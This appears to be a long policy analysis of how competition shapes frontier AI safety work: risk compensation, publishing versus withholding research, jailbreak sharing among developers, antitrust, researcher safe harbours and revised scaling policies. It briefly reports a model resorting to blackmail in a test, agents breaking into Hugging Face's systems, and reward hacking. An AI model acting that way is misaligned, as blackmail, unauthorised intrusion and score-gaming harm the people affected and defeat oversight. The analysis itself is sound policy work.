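In one example, enmity between two states is fairly low and one is ahead. If each use of the most powerful version has more than about a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, there is an equilibrium in which both states hold back at first. Between about 17 and 20 per cent, the laggard still holds back. Below 17 per cent, both always use the most powerful version they can. Safety research that lowers the risk from 21 to 16 per cent can raise the overall chance of disaster because it removes the reason for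 caution. Further improvements then help, since the states are already taking as much risk as they can.

Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes wait to share safety work until it reduces the danger substantially, or concentrate on making a less powerful version of the technology safer. But when rivals are bitter, even a small improvement can help, because they may already be using their most dangerous technology.

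A full reversal is probably rare. Modeling Cooperation, a group that built an interactive version of a closely related model, calls it an edge case that is very unlikely in practice. It requires a safety improvement that works equally well at every level of performance and a particular rule for who wins. Losing part of the gain is more plausible. In Gan's model, making safety research 25 per cent more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 per cent if the companies kept the same speed. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66 per cent. Across the improvements Gan tries, faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 per cent of the gain.

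Whether safety work encourages restraint or racing also depends on what the work does. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress favours restraint because firms can advance safely sooner, but reducing the danger of running ahead of safety favours racing. A test that reveals a hidden danger could slow a developer down, so the argument that sharing backfires applies better to safeguards than to evaluations.

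Frontier safety frameworks are designed to allow some risk compensation. A company that finds a better safeguard may release a model it would otherwise have held back. Whether total risk rises depends on how much risk the company accepts, and SaferAI found no framework that states a limit combining probability and severity. A limit on total risk would catch the 5 per cent rise in the example, but a limit on risk per use would not.

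Shared safeguards may help most at careless companies. According to Modeling Cooperation, a company that already pushes performance as far as it can has little room to take more risk in response to a safeguard. That strengthens the case for getting published methods to the least careful companies, although they may also be the least willing to adopt them.

### Who remains responsible

If safety is treated as everyone's responsibility, a leading developer can argue that its own failures are part of a wider failure to cooperate. Blomquist and colleagues support broad cooperation but warn that calling AI safety a global public good could make the companies and states with the most power over it less accountable. The warning applies to any company that makes its precautions conditional on its rivals', as Anthropic now does in part.

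The economic models give some support to this warning. A developer with the most capable model may be the largest source of risk, and its rivals' carelessness does not reduce the harm its own model could do. A company that would gain from a safeguard even if nobody else used it cannot blame free riding if it fails to fund it. The collective action argument applies much more strongly to delays, since a rival could use the time to get ahead.

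Blomquist and colleagues see another danger in the label. If governments expect companies to pay for all the research and give away every advance, companies may do less research. In the opening example, Larch might stop creating methods if it had to publish each one at a loss. A subsidy or a shared fund would avoid this, but requiring publication without funding could make it worse.

Some safety work is also much easier to share than the rest. Blomquist and colleagues think developers can separate testing protocols, incident response plans, audit tools and shutdown mechanisms from work that makes AI more capable. Other work, including technical alignment research and evaluations that depend on sophisticated AI reasoning, is closely tied to capabilities. They suggest trusted intermediaries could pass on the main methods while protecting sensitive details. They also warn of "safety-washing",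 in which a developer presents an advance in capability as an advance in safety.

Countries can regulate safety before they reach an international agreement. Nuclear safety developed mainly through national regulation, and the accident at Three Mile Island led to American reforms before it contributed to international standards. Blomquist and colleagues think AI safety could develop the same way, which would leave each government clearly responsible for the developers in its own territory.

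### Testing the assumptions

Researchers can check the maintenance cost in the publication model fairly directly. Arcadia Impact's work on Inspect Evals, for example, has cost very little by a frontier developer's standards, so maintenance costs are unlikely to be the main reason companies withhold such software. Lost advantage, legal exposure or the danger of the contents may matter more, but these are harder to measure. Adopters' records of the time they saved would help estimate v, if they also included the time spent on repairs.

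The assumption that being first brings a large advantage is more doubtful. Askell and colleagues point out that later entrants can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes and face clearer rules. Data on how often customers switch to newer models would help settle this for AI, because a company loses less by waiting if customers switch easily.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants responded to their opponents' earlier choices and chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind. This fits part of Stafford and colleagues' account, in which a capable laggard that badly wants to win takes more risks than it would in a close race. Because players in a game do not have boards, regulators or customers, the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

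Nobody can check the chance of catastrophe in the same way, and some results depend on it. When Gan lowers the assumed risk at full speed from 75 to 25 per cent, the race is still more dangerous than a common rule, but competing for the prize accounts for less of the extra danger. Its share falls from 65 to 44 per cent, averaged over two ways of calculating it, and a larger share comes from each company ignoring the harm its speed could do to the others.

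Risk compensation is easier to investigate. A company could record how often a safeguard fails, how much people use the model, and which releases or new uses the safeguard made possible. If failures per million uses fell by 30 per cent while use rose by 50 per cent, researchers would still need to estimate how much use would have grown without the safeguard, which they could do by comparing products that received it at different times. Developers rarely publish these figures, but the evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI may be able to ask for them.

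## Companies' reasons for publishing and for withholding

The simple economic model of publishing uses one number, b, for everything a developer privately gains or loses by releasing a safety method. In practice, b covers recruiting, customers, regulators, embarrassment and lawsuits, and the evidence about these is uneven. This section calls a reason "stated" if a company or its staff give it, "inferred" if outsiders deduce it from the company's incentives, and "measured" if someone has checked it against what companies do.

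| Decision | Reason | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | Recruitment | Stated (Anthropic's chief executive) |
| Publish | Customers' trust | Stated briefly (Anthropic's chief executive) and inferred (investment analysts) |
| Publish | Influence on regulation | Stated (Anthropic staff); critics infer a self-interested version |
| Publish | Criticism that improves the work | Inferred from errors that outsiders have found |
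| Publish | Pressure on rivals | Stated (Anthropic's chief executive); publication dates measure it indirectly |
| Withhold | Staff time | Stated (an Anthropic researcher) |
| Withhold | Competitive advantage | Stated (former Google DeepMind researchers) |
| Withhold | Safety methods that also improve products | Inferred |
| Withhold | Embarrassment | Stated (former OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff) |
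| Withhold | Liability for promises | Inferred |

### The "race to the top"

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made the best-known argument that publishing is worthwhile. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he writes that Anthropic aims to make AI companies compete on safety. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), gives three ways this could lower the risk from every company's models. Other companies can adopt published safety techniques. Responsible practices attract talented people, which gives rivals a reason to match those practices. Detailed public analyses of risk also help society oversee the industry.

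Amodei bases the claim about talent on experience of hiring. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and Amodei writes that many joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. Amodei asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. After a few do, those companies almost always become "much more interested" in it. Amodei sometimes sees the same effect through customers and the media, and thinks people underestimate it because it works through many separate decisions.

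This is plausible, since skilled researchers are scarce and a company notices quickly when it loses one. But Amodei names no practice or rival and gives no figures. The recruits are also a skewed sample because they all chose Anthropic, and a recruit who came mainly for the pay might prefer to give a nobler reason. A rival can also be interested in a practice without adopting it.

Comparing rivals would give better evidence of whether competition for recruits leads companies to publish. Suppose a hypothetical developer, Larch, starts publishing risk reports and then hires thirty people who turned down one competitor and three who turned down another. If competition for recruits matters, the first competitor should publish similar reports sooner than the second. If both publish in the month before a legal deadline, the law is a better explanation.

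The history of the frameworks gives the argument some independent support. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed Anthropic's first policy with their own within eight months, before the Seoul commitments and before any state required a framework. But SaferAI's scores are evidence against a strong effect. If good practices reliably spread to rivals, more companies would have adopted the governance measures their peers had already published.

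Embedded evaluators, such as METR's staff at Anthropic, are a more recent case. Anthropic committed to them in September 2026, and OpenAI followed in November. That order fits Amodei's account, but the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had also called for similar steps across the industry, and OpenAI had its own reason to act after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each of these influenced OpenAI's decision.

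Amodei accepts that the strategy contains a tension. A leading company has more influence over its rivals, but staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field. A leader can also influence rivals to lower their standards, and GovAI worries that others will use Anthropic's looser 2026 policy as an excuse. Rivals can raise Anthropic's standards too. GovAI notes that in the same policy, the company promises to match competitors' safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same. In *Two Anthropics*, the blogger Dubach argues that the race to the top increasingly conflicts with what Anthropic has become, a company whose valuation rose from $183 billion in September 2025 to $380 billion the following February. This growth does not refute the case for a race to the top, since a bigger company has more influence, but it does make any practice that delays a product more expensive.

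### Customers, regulators and critics

The investment research firm Morningstar, in *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, warns that safety failures could damage business customers' trust and calls safety central to Anthropic's brand. That is a good reason to publish evidence about failures that would harm customers directly, such as an agent obeying instructions hidden in a web page, but a weak reason to publish evidence about AI-assisted pandemics. A bank that switches to a more careful developer gets a more reliable product, but its exposure to such a pandemic hardly changes, because that risk comes from every developer's models. Customers may therefore reward the safety work that matters least to a frontier safety framework.

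Companies openly aimed to influence regulation from the start. Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that voluntary policies were meant to be useful whether or not governments became serious about AI risk. If governments did, they could treat the companies' practices as a minimum standard for regulation, and if they did not, those practices might be the best anyone could get. Karnofsky also hoped the policies would tie tests to threat models and create common knowledge about whether models were becoming dangerous. Both aims require publication, since regulators need to see the policies to build on them.

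Anthropic has since proposed a law of its own. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the largest developers would have to publish a safety framework, issue system cards for high-risk models and release a risk report at least every six months. They would also have to hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. To stop companies from seeking out lenient evaluators, Anthropic suggests a system for rating and assigning them.

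Anthropic already does most of this, so the law would cost it less than it would cost a rival starting from nothing. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the proposals would revive accusations that the company wants strict rules to lock in its dominance, or uses frightening scenarios as marketing. The Washington Examiner's opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* makes the first accusation in its subtitle, which calls Amodei's fears convenient for crushing the competition. Karpf's more measured *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but points out that the person proposing the rules runs the company that is winning the race and was about to sell shares to the public.

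The strength of this criticism depends on who would have to comply. If the reports cost $5 million a year, a developer with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.05 per cent of it, while one with $500 million would spend 1 per cent. This would give the larger company an advantage, but one too small to keep a serious competitor out. Anthropic's thresholds would also exempt small start-ups. Amodei now also proposes limits on how fast companies may improve their models, which could protect a leader far more than a duty to publish would.

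Other critics think that Anthropic's published promises won it goodwill it had not earned. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on trust, raises the question of how much the company gained from people who acted on promises it later dropped. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees saying that the original policy was an explicit commitment and that outsiders should hold the company to it. We can't tell from one person's memory how common such conversations were, but a company could benefit from them when it publishes a promise and keep that benefit after withdrawing the promise.

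The generous and cynical readings of a company's motives lead to different predictions only when publishing would hurt the company. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail in an artificial test, and got unflattering press coverage for it. A company interested only in its image would probably have left that out, although candour also impresses the safety researchers Anthropic wants to hire.

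It is easier to show that companies benefit from outside criticism of their published tests than that they publish to get it. METR's review of SWE-bench Verified, for example, depended on the tasks being public. Amodei's essay mentions public oversight in general terms, but better tests may more often be a result of publishing than a reason for it.

### What staff say about unpublished work

*On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 forum analysis, collects accounts from current and former employees. Its author is confident that the leading developers keep some safety research internal, but much less sure why.

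| Company | Accounts of openness | Accounts of withholding |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A researcher, Leo Gao, reported that the company publishes most of its research relevant to existential risk | A former employee, Calvin French-Owen, wrote that it does not publish most of its safety work; another, Steven Adler, met resistance on several projects |
| Google DeepMind | It published a paper of about 100 pages on its approach to safety | The *Financial Times* reported a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI |
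| Anthropic | Two researchers described wide freedom to publish, even at some commercial cost | The same two agreed that the company does not publish everything |

Gao and French-Owen were describing different work, though their accounts seem to contradict each other. French-Owen meant all of OpenAI's safety work, most of which deals with practical problems such as abuse, political bias and prompt injection. Gao meant research on threats to human survival, and added that colleagues might feel more pressure. Both could be right if OpenAI publishes most of a small research programme and little of a much larger engineering effort.

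These accounts cannot show what share of safety work is published. Counting papers is not enough, because the share also depends on how many projects a company finished. A company that publishes 40 safety papers a year has published 80 per cent of its work if it finished 50 projects, but 10 per cent if it finished 400. Concordia AI's survey of Chinese developers avoided this problem by asking only whether a company had published any risk evaluation results. For research, the evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI could ask for a list of finished projects and publish the totals without revealing what the projects contained.

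Delay matters as well as secrecy, because a six-month embargo can keep a safety method from rivals until they have released the models it would have improved.

### Why a company keeps safety work to itself

The most ordinary reason for not publishing is the time it takes, and according to the forum analysis, benign reasons like this probably account for most unpublished work. An Anthropic researcher described teams weighing how useful a paper would be against the effort of writing it. Much safety work consists of small engineering improvements to published methods. Few researchers would think these improvements worth a paper, although reading about them might save another developer weeks.

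Competition is a more self-interested reason to withhold research. Former Google DeepMind researchers told the *Financial Times* that the company had become wary of publishing papers that could help competitors. In interviews by Sandhaus and colleagues, people in the self-driving car industry similarly treated safety knowledge as private property that gave their companies an edge, and hesitated to share crash data. Some also feared that the way they collected and labelled the data would reveal how their systems worked.

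The comparison with self-driving cars is imperfect. A self-driving car company must show that its cars are safe before putting them on the road, so safety knowledge gets it to market sooner. AI developers have mostly faced no such test, so they have had less to gain by keeping safety knowledge secret. If California adopts the baseline standards its governor proposed in November 2026, a developer that knows how to meet them cheaply would have a new reason to keep its method secret. A state that sets such standards might do well to also require or pay for publication of the methods.

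Some safety methods also make a better product. Developers want to stop reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task, because it could become dangerous in a more capable model. Stopping it also makes a coding assistant worth more to customers. Researchers intended reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, to align models with human wishes. It also made profitable chatbots possible, and the profits paid for more capable models. A company can withhold such a method because it sincerely wants to avoid speeding up its rivals, or because it wants to keep its advantage over them. Outsiders cannot observe which reason applies, so they can only infer the motive.

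Staff accounts give firmer support for embarrassment as a reason to withhold research. A former policy researcher at OpenAI said that it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. Former Google DeepMind researchers described similar caution about results that made the company's Gemini models look worse or less safe than rivals' models. According to the forum analysis, a company may also hide a safety technique it considers too expensive, because people might ask why the company does not use it. Withholding findings about unsolved problems is especially harmful because other developers need those findings most.

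Companies also have better reasons to withhold their work. Test content can be hazardous, and publishing a successful way around a released model's safeguards would help attackers. Early findings can cause false alarms. Some researchers also worry that a model trained on papers about AI misbehaviour might learn to expect this of itself. According to the forum analysis, this risk probably doesn't outweigh the benefits of publishing, and developers could filter the papers out of their training data instead.

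### Promises, lawsuits and shareholders

A publicly traded company could owe investors far more for a broken promise than SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million.

Under American securities law, people who bought shares in an offering can sue if the registration document contained a materially false statement or a misleading omission of a material fact. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Suppose Larch sells 50 million shares at $100 each. The registration document states that Larch runs an uplift trial before every major release, but it skipped the latest one. An accident reveals this, and the price falls to $80. The buyers could claim up to 50 million × $20 = $1 billion, a thousand times SB 53's maximum penalty. Larch could reduce this amount by showing that part of the fall had other causes.

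Anthropic filed for a public offering in October 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from its own technology. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), finds the warning brief and thinks the filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. He also notes that Anthropic commits in the filing to embedded evaluators, but not to slowing down unless the whole industry does.

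According to The State of AI, a commentary site, Anthropic faced a dilemma. A blunt statement of the risk gives any future plaintiff evidence, while a mild one may contradict what the company's own researchers say in public. The contradiction seems the greater danger to me, because a warning protects a company against the complaint that it hid something.

Liability to investors will therefore probably lead companies to publish vaguer frameworks but fuller system cards. Like SB 53, it discourages firm promises. But it encourages companies to disclose bad results, because shareholders who have read about a danger cannot easily say that the company concealed it. Investors who follow Morningstar's advice to look for information on safety incidents, testing and monitoring would also reward disclosure. Rival developers could then learn more from a company's results but would find its rules harder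 to copy. This prediction is based on incentives, and Anthropic's next few policies and Risk Reports will be the first real test of it.

### Sharing among rivals without publication

Companies can also share safety work only with one another. They do so mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that drew up the taxonomy of evaluations. In testimony to Congress in June, Meserole (2026), the forum's executive director, named Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as members.

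In March 2025 all the Forum's members signed an agreement, described in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, to exchange three kinds of information: vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get past a model's safeguards); threats, such as groups trying to steal or manipulate a model; and worrying capabilities, including help with weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous action. Sharing is voluntary, and only members receive the information. The Forum had already arranged for researchers at other firms to hear about several jailbreaks Anthropic had found.

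A year later, the Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had used this material to write guidance on how models should answer biology and cybersecurity questions that have both harmless and dangerous uses, and to build accompanying evaluation datasets. It planned to try sharing with frontier developers outside the Forum, and to create more tools too sensitive to publish.

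Sharing working jailbreaks only among members is a sensible use of a club good, because a public collection would help attackers, while six companies can all use a private one to repair their models. But the progress report comes from the Forum itself, which does not disclose in it how many items members shared, who contributed most or which safeguards changed. Outsiders would therefore not know if a member signed the agreement and read everything but contributed nothing.

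The agreement also leaves out the developers whose carelessness might matter most. xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek, which all received poor grades in the *AI Safety Index*, are not members. If Larch is outside the group, a jailbreak that Anthropic and Google fixed in March may still work on Larch's model in December. Academics cannot check the shared datasets for errors, and the public cannot tell whether a test that several companies use is any good. The Forum could reduce these problems by publishing a yearly count of what members shared and releasing old jailbreaks once they no longer work.

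Members also use the channel to protect their businesses, and rivals seem most willing to cooperate when the work serves both safety and profit. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies share information through the Forum to detect distillation, in which a competitor trains its model on their models' outputs. The companies can call this safety work because copying may spread dangerous abilities without the safeguards, but copying also takes customers from them.

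### What competition law allows

In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever the companies' reasons. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, applies these rules to several ways developers might halt work on a dangerous model. The rows below on pauses follow that analysis, and the row on publication extends its reasoning.

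| What the companies do | Main legal concern |
|---|---|
| One publishes a test that anyone can use | Very little, because there is no agreement |
| Each decides for itself to pause under public pressure | Very little, for the same reason |
| Rivals exchange safety information in a closed group | They might align their commercial plans or disadvantage outsiders |
| Each hires the same auditor, whose findings trigger pauses | One company's failed test reduces another's output |
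| All agree to pause together | A court may see a limit on output, illegal whatever its purpose |

Felstead points out that the features that would make a joint pause work, such as firm commitments, notification, verification and penalties for cheating, would also prove to a court that an agreement existed.

Safety may not be an accepted defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work, but the Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. AI developers could reply that a pandemic would harm people who never bought their product, and Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to that argument. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation and damages of three times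 any loss that subscribers prove.

AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports on a suit filed in September alleging that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers. The claim is unproven, and it concerns a slowdown rather than shared tests. But the suit shows that the legal risk is real, because private plaintiffs can sue regardless of the federal government's position.

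Official guidance used to reduce such uncertainty, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on collaboration in December 2024 and advised companies to read the statutes and cases instead, according to the American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges*. In February 2026 the agencies asked for comments on new guidelines. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, wanted clear protection for cooperation on AI safety and cybersecurity. In *AAI Provides Comprehensive Analysis of Competitor Collaborations to FTC and DOJ*, the American Antitrust Institute recommended that the agencies not protect any category in advance.

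Companies say that the law holds them back. Lawfare reported in March that Anthropic had said legal clarity would help determine "whether and how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards". The International Center for Law & Economics cites reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were unsure what they could lawfully share even about distillation. In April, Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, wanted a strong American industry but warned companies about unlawful information-sharing and collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

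The debate became much more heated in September, when Amodei asked for permission to coordinate a slowdown. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson thought everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. Ferguson, giving a personal opinion, feared barriers that would protect the leading companies from challengers. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* shows that the administration took a similar view, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

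In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a November collection of antitrust specialists' views, most contributors opposed an antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it expects to challenge a particular plan. One warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought an ordinary standard-setting body could set the standards under existing law. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies can already do more joint safety work than the dispute over an exemption suggests.

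Most of this dispute is about slowing down, which has little to do with sharing a test. The Forum's members have exchanged jailbreaks for more than a year under procedures designed to comply with antitrust law. The legal risk grows when a closed group gains a commercial advantage. ProMarket, a competition policy publication, criticises Project Glasswing on this ground, because about 40 large firms share technical data and get an advanced AI model to secure their systems before their rivals can. A company worried about giving a test to one competitor could avoid most of the problem by publishing it. Competition law therefore explains some reluctance to share hazardous material privately, but it is a weak reason not to publish harmless methods.

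### Protecting outside researchers

Independent researchers can supply tests and results that companies would rather not publish, but they also face legal risks. Testing a model's safeguards requires trying to get harmful answers from it, which the developer's terms of service usually forbid. According to *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, some researchers fear that the company will suspend their accounts or take legal action if they run these tests or publish the findings.

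Under the proposal, major developers would promise not to take legal action against researchers for good-faith safety work in the public interest (a legal safe harbour) or suspend their accounts for it (a technical safe harbour). Some companies already run access programmes for researchers, but the proposal describes these as a poor substitute because they represent a limited part of the research community, are underfunded and are not independent of the company's interests.

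Even an unlikely lawsuit can be the largest expected cost of a small study. Suppose a test needs $4,000 of access to a model and carries a 5 per cent chance of a legal dispute costing $100,000. The expected legal cost is 0.05 × $100,000 = $5,000, which is more than the cost of access. A credible promise from the company not to sue would cut the expected total from $9,000 to $4,000 without a subsidy. The benefit could be greater for a university whose lawyers refuse any project that might end in court.

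A developer can reasonably worry that criminals will pose as researchers. It could require people to register before testing, report serious flaws to it privately, and give it a fixed time to repair them before publishing. The time limit matters because a company that could delay publication indefinitely would regain the control it had promised to give up.

With a safe harbour, a researcher using an ordinary account could publish a bad result that the developer would have kept to itself. Companies can redact the reports of METR and other embedded evaluators. But a safe harbour would not cover models that a company uses only internally, or replace the access that embedded evaluators now have.

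## Two frameworks changed under competition: Anthropic and OpenAI

A framework is easy for a developer to follow until it would delay a model or require expensive security. Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026 and gave its competitors' behaviour as the main reason. OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its framework in April 2025, then announced a rewrite in August 2026 as one of its models approached the framework's most severe threshold. Developers borrow strong terms from each other's frameworks, so weaker terms could spread the same way.

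### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic used to promise publicly that it would not train or release a model capable of catastrophic damage unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, 2025). Anthropic originally said this meant it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outran its safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

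Anthropic left this promise out of version 3.0. The table follows GovAI's comparison of the old and new texts.

| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards that are not ready in time | An implied pause in training and release | No general promise to pause |
| Safeguards for more capable models | Standards for two levels beyond current models | Standards for the next level only |
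| Security against theft by states | A requirement at higher levels | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| AI that does AI research | Two thresholds, the lower one at the work of an entry-level researcher | One threshold, at two years of 2018–2024 progress in a single year |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Covered | Not covered |
| Sabotage by AI systems | No separate category | A new category |

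Anthropic kept all its existing protections. It mainly gave up the obligation to build stronger ones later, which would have been hardest to meet for security against state-backed thieves.

The change to the research thresholds mattered sooner. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, Anthropic had to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Anthropic dropped that threshold in the same month that it reported difficulty ruling out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached it. Its new Risk Reports may cover some of the same material, but Anthropic no longer promises to make the case.

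### The earlier escape clause

The old promise always had an exception. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was moving so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent. GovAI notes that Anthropic widened this exception in the second version of the policy, in October 2024. Anthropic could then lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. In return, it promised to invest significantly in persuading the US government to act.

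METR had recommended an exception of this kind to all developers in its September 2023 proposal. It said a company that used the exception should tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 instead of invoking the exception, which reversed the default. Suppose a hypothetical developer, Larch, has a policy that requires ten protections at the next threshold, with an exception if its rivals have only four. Larch replaces it with a policy that requires four, and more only if its rivals adopt them. The two policies can lead to the same result if Larch knows exactly what its rivals do, but if it doesn't, the old policy leaves it with ten protections and the new one with four. This uncertainty will be common because developers keep much of their security secret.

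### The collective action argument

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argued that the risk to society depends on all developers together. If one paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. One executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

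The argument depends on how rivals respond to a pause. Suppose Larch has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe over the next year, and a careless rival has a 6 per cent chance. If the chances are independent, the total risk is 1 − 0.98 × 0.94, or 7.9 per cent. If Larch pauses and nothing else changes, the risk falls to 6 per cent. A pause would increase the total risk only if it pushed the rival's risk above 7.9 per cent, an increase of nearly a third.

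That could happen if the rival depended on safety methods that Larch would have published, or if Larch would have persuaded the government to regulate. The opposite could also happen, because a rival with nobody close behind has less reason to hurry. Anthropic's argument is more convincing over several years than over one, since a company that falls far behind may never regain its influence.

### Karnofsky's defence

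Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, attributes it more to design flaws in the old policy than to competition. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach the higher thresholds within about two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the models from state-backed attackers by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar.

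Requirements like these give a company a reason not to admit that it has reached a threshold. Suppose Larch's staff are evenly split on whether a model has crossed one. They can risk wrongly declaring it crossed if the result is more logging and a long report. But if the result is stopping work for two years, they will look much harder for faults in the tests.

Karnofsky also judges the old policy by what it got people to do. He believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks on chemical and biological weapons without something like the policy, because the work needed help from many departments with other priorities. He is less sure about the policy's effect on security. It led Anthropic to concentrate on protecting model weights, possibly at the expense of ordinary security work. The requirements for the next level were so daunting and abstract that the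 earlier urgency disappeared.

A voluntary pause was never one of Karnofsky's main goals, and he doubts that a lone pause would persuade others of the danger. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk from biological weapons was low. More than nine months later, even after a well-funded randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that stopped work while the evidence was this unclear might seem to be raising a false alarm. Karnofsky accepts that a unilateral pause could someday be the best choice, but he doesn't want Anthropic to commit to one in advance. He also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the widespread impression that it had made such a commitment.

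### Three promises about competitors

Anthropic kept some of its promises to delay a model. An appendix to version 3.0 of its policy sets out what it will do in three situations. In this policy, a "highly capable" model is one that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise | Delay if necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
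| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make strong arguments for safety | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at comparable or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match or exceed it | Not necessarily |

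The promises to delay apply when Anthropic is well ahead or when every relevant competitor is careful. A single careless competitor with a similar model would free Anthropic from both promises. The industry may be in the most danger in that situation, but Anthropic thinks pausing alone would do the least good then.

Anthropic will also struggle to establish that all its competitors are careful. If four competitors have highly capable models and Anthropic is 90 per cent confident in each one's protections, it can be only 66 per cent confident in all four (0.9⁴), assuming its doubts about them are independent. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether a situation applies and will have to use its judgement.

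The promise to match a better safeguard is the one most closely tied to published safety work. To act on it, Anthropic needs strong evidence that a rival's safeguard works and some idea of its cost. A developer that publishes both, instead of keeping its safeguard secret, puts pressure on Anthropic to catch up.

The cost condition is looser than it may seem. Suppose Larch publishes a monitoring system that costs it $20 million a year. If the same system would cost Anthropic $40 million because its infrastructure is different, Anthropic could argue that the promise no longer applied, even if it had far more money than Larch. A promise to adopt safeguards that cost less than a stated share of revenue would be harder to avoid.

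### GovAI's verdict and the critics

GovAI's reviewers disliked the rewrite at first but became more positive after studying it. They considered three choices for Anthropic. It could have honored its promise and paused, but it would have fallen behind. It could have left the promise in place and used the exception, but this would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which the reviewers preferred to leaving in place a commitment it would not follow.

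They still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking an explicit promise would have brought intense scrutiny, and they doubted that a Risk Report admitting to high risk would bring as much. They also thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before deploying models above a certain level of ability.

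A more hostile essay, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on for important decisions. This is the most serious criticism because a promise to stop matters only when stopping would hurt the company. If a company can withdraw the promise as that time approaches, employees and regulators have to treat the rest of its framework as a description of its current intentions.

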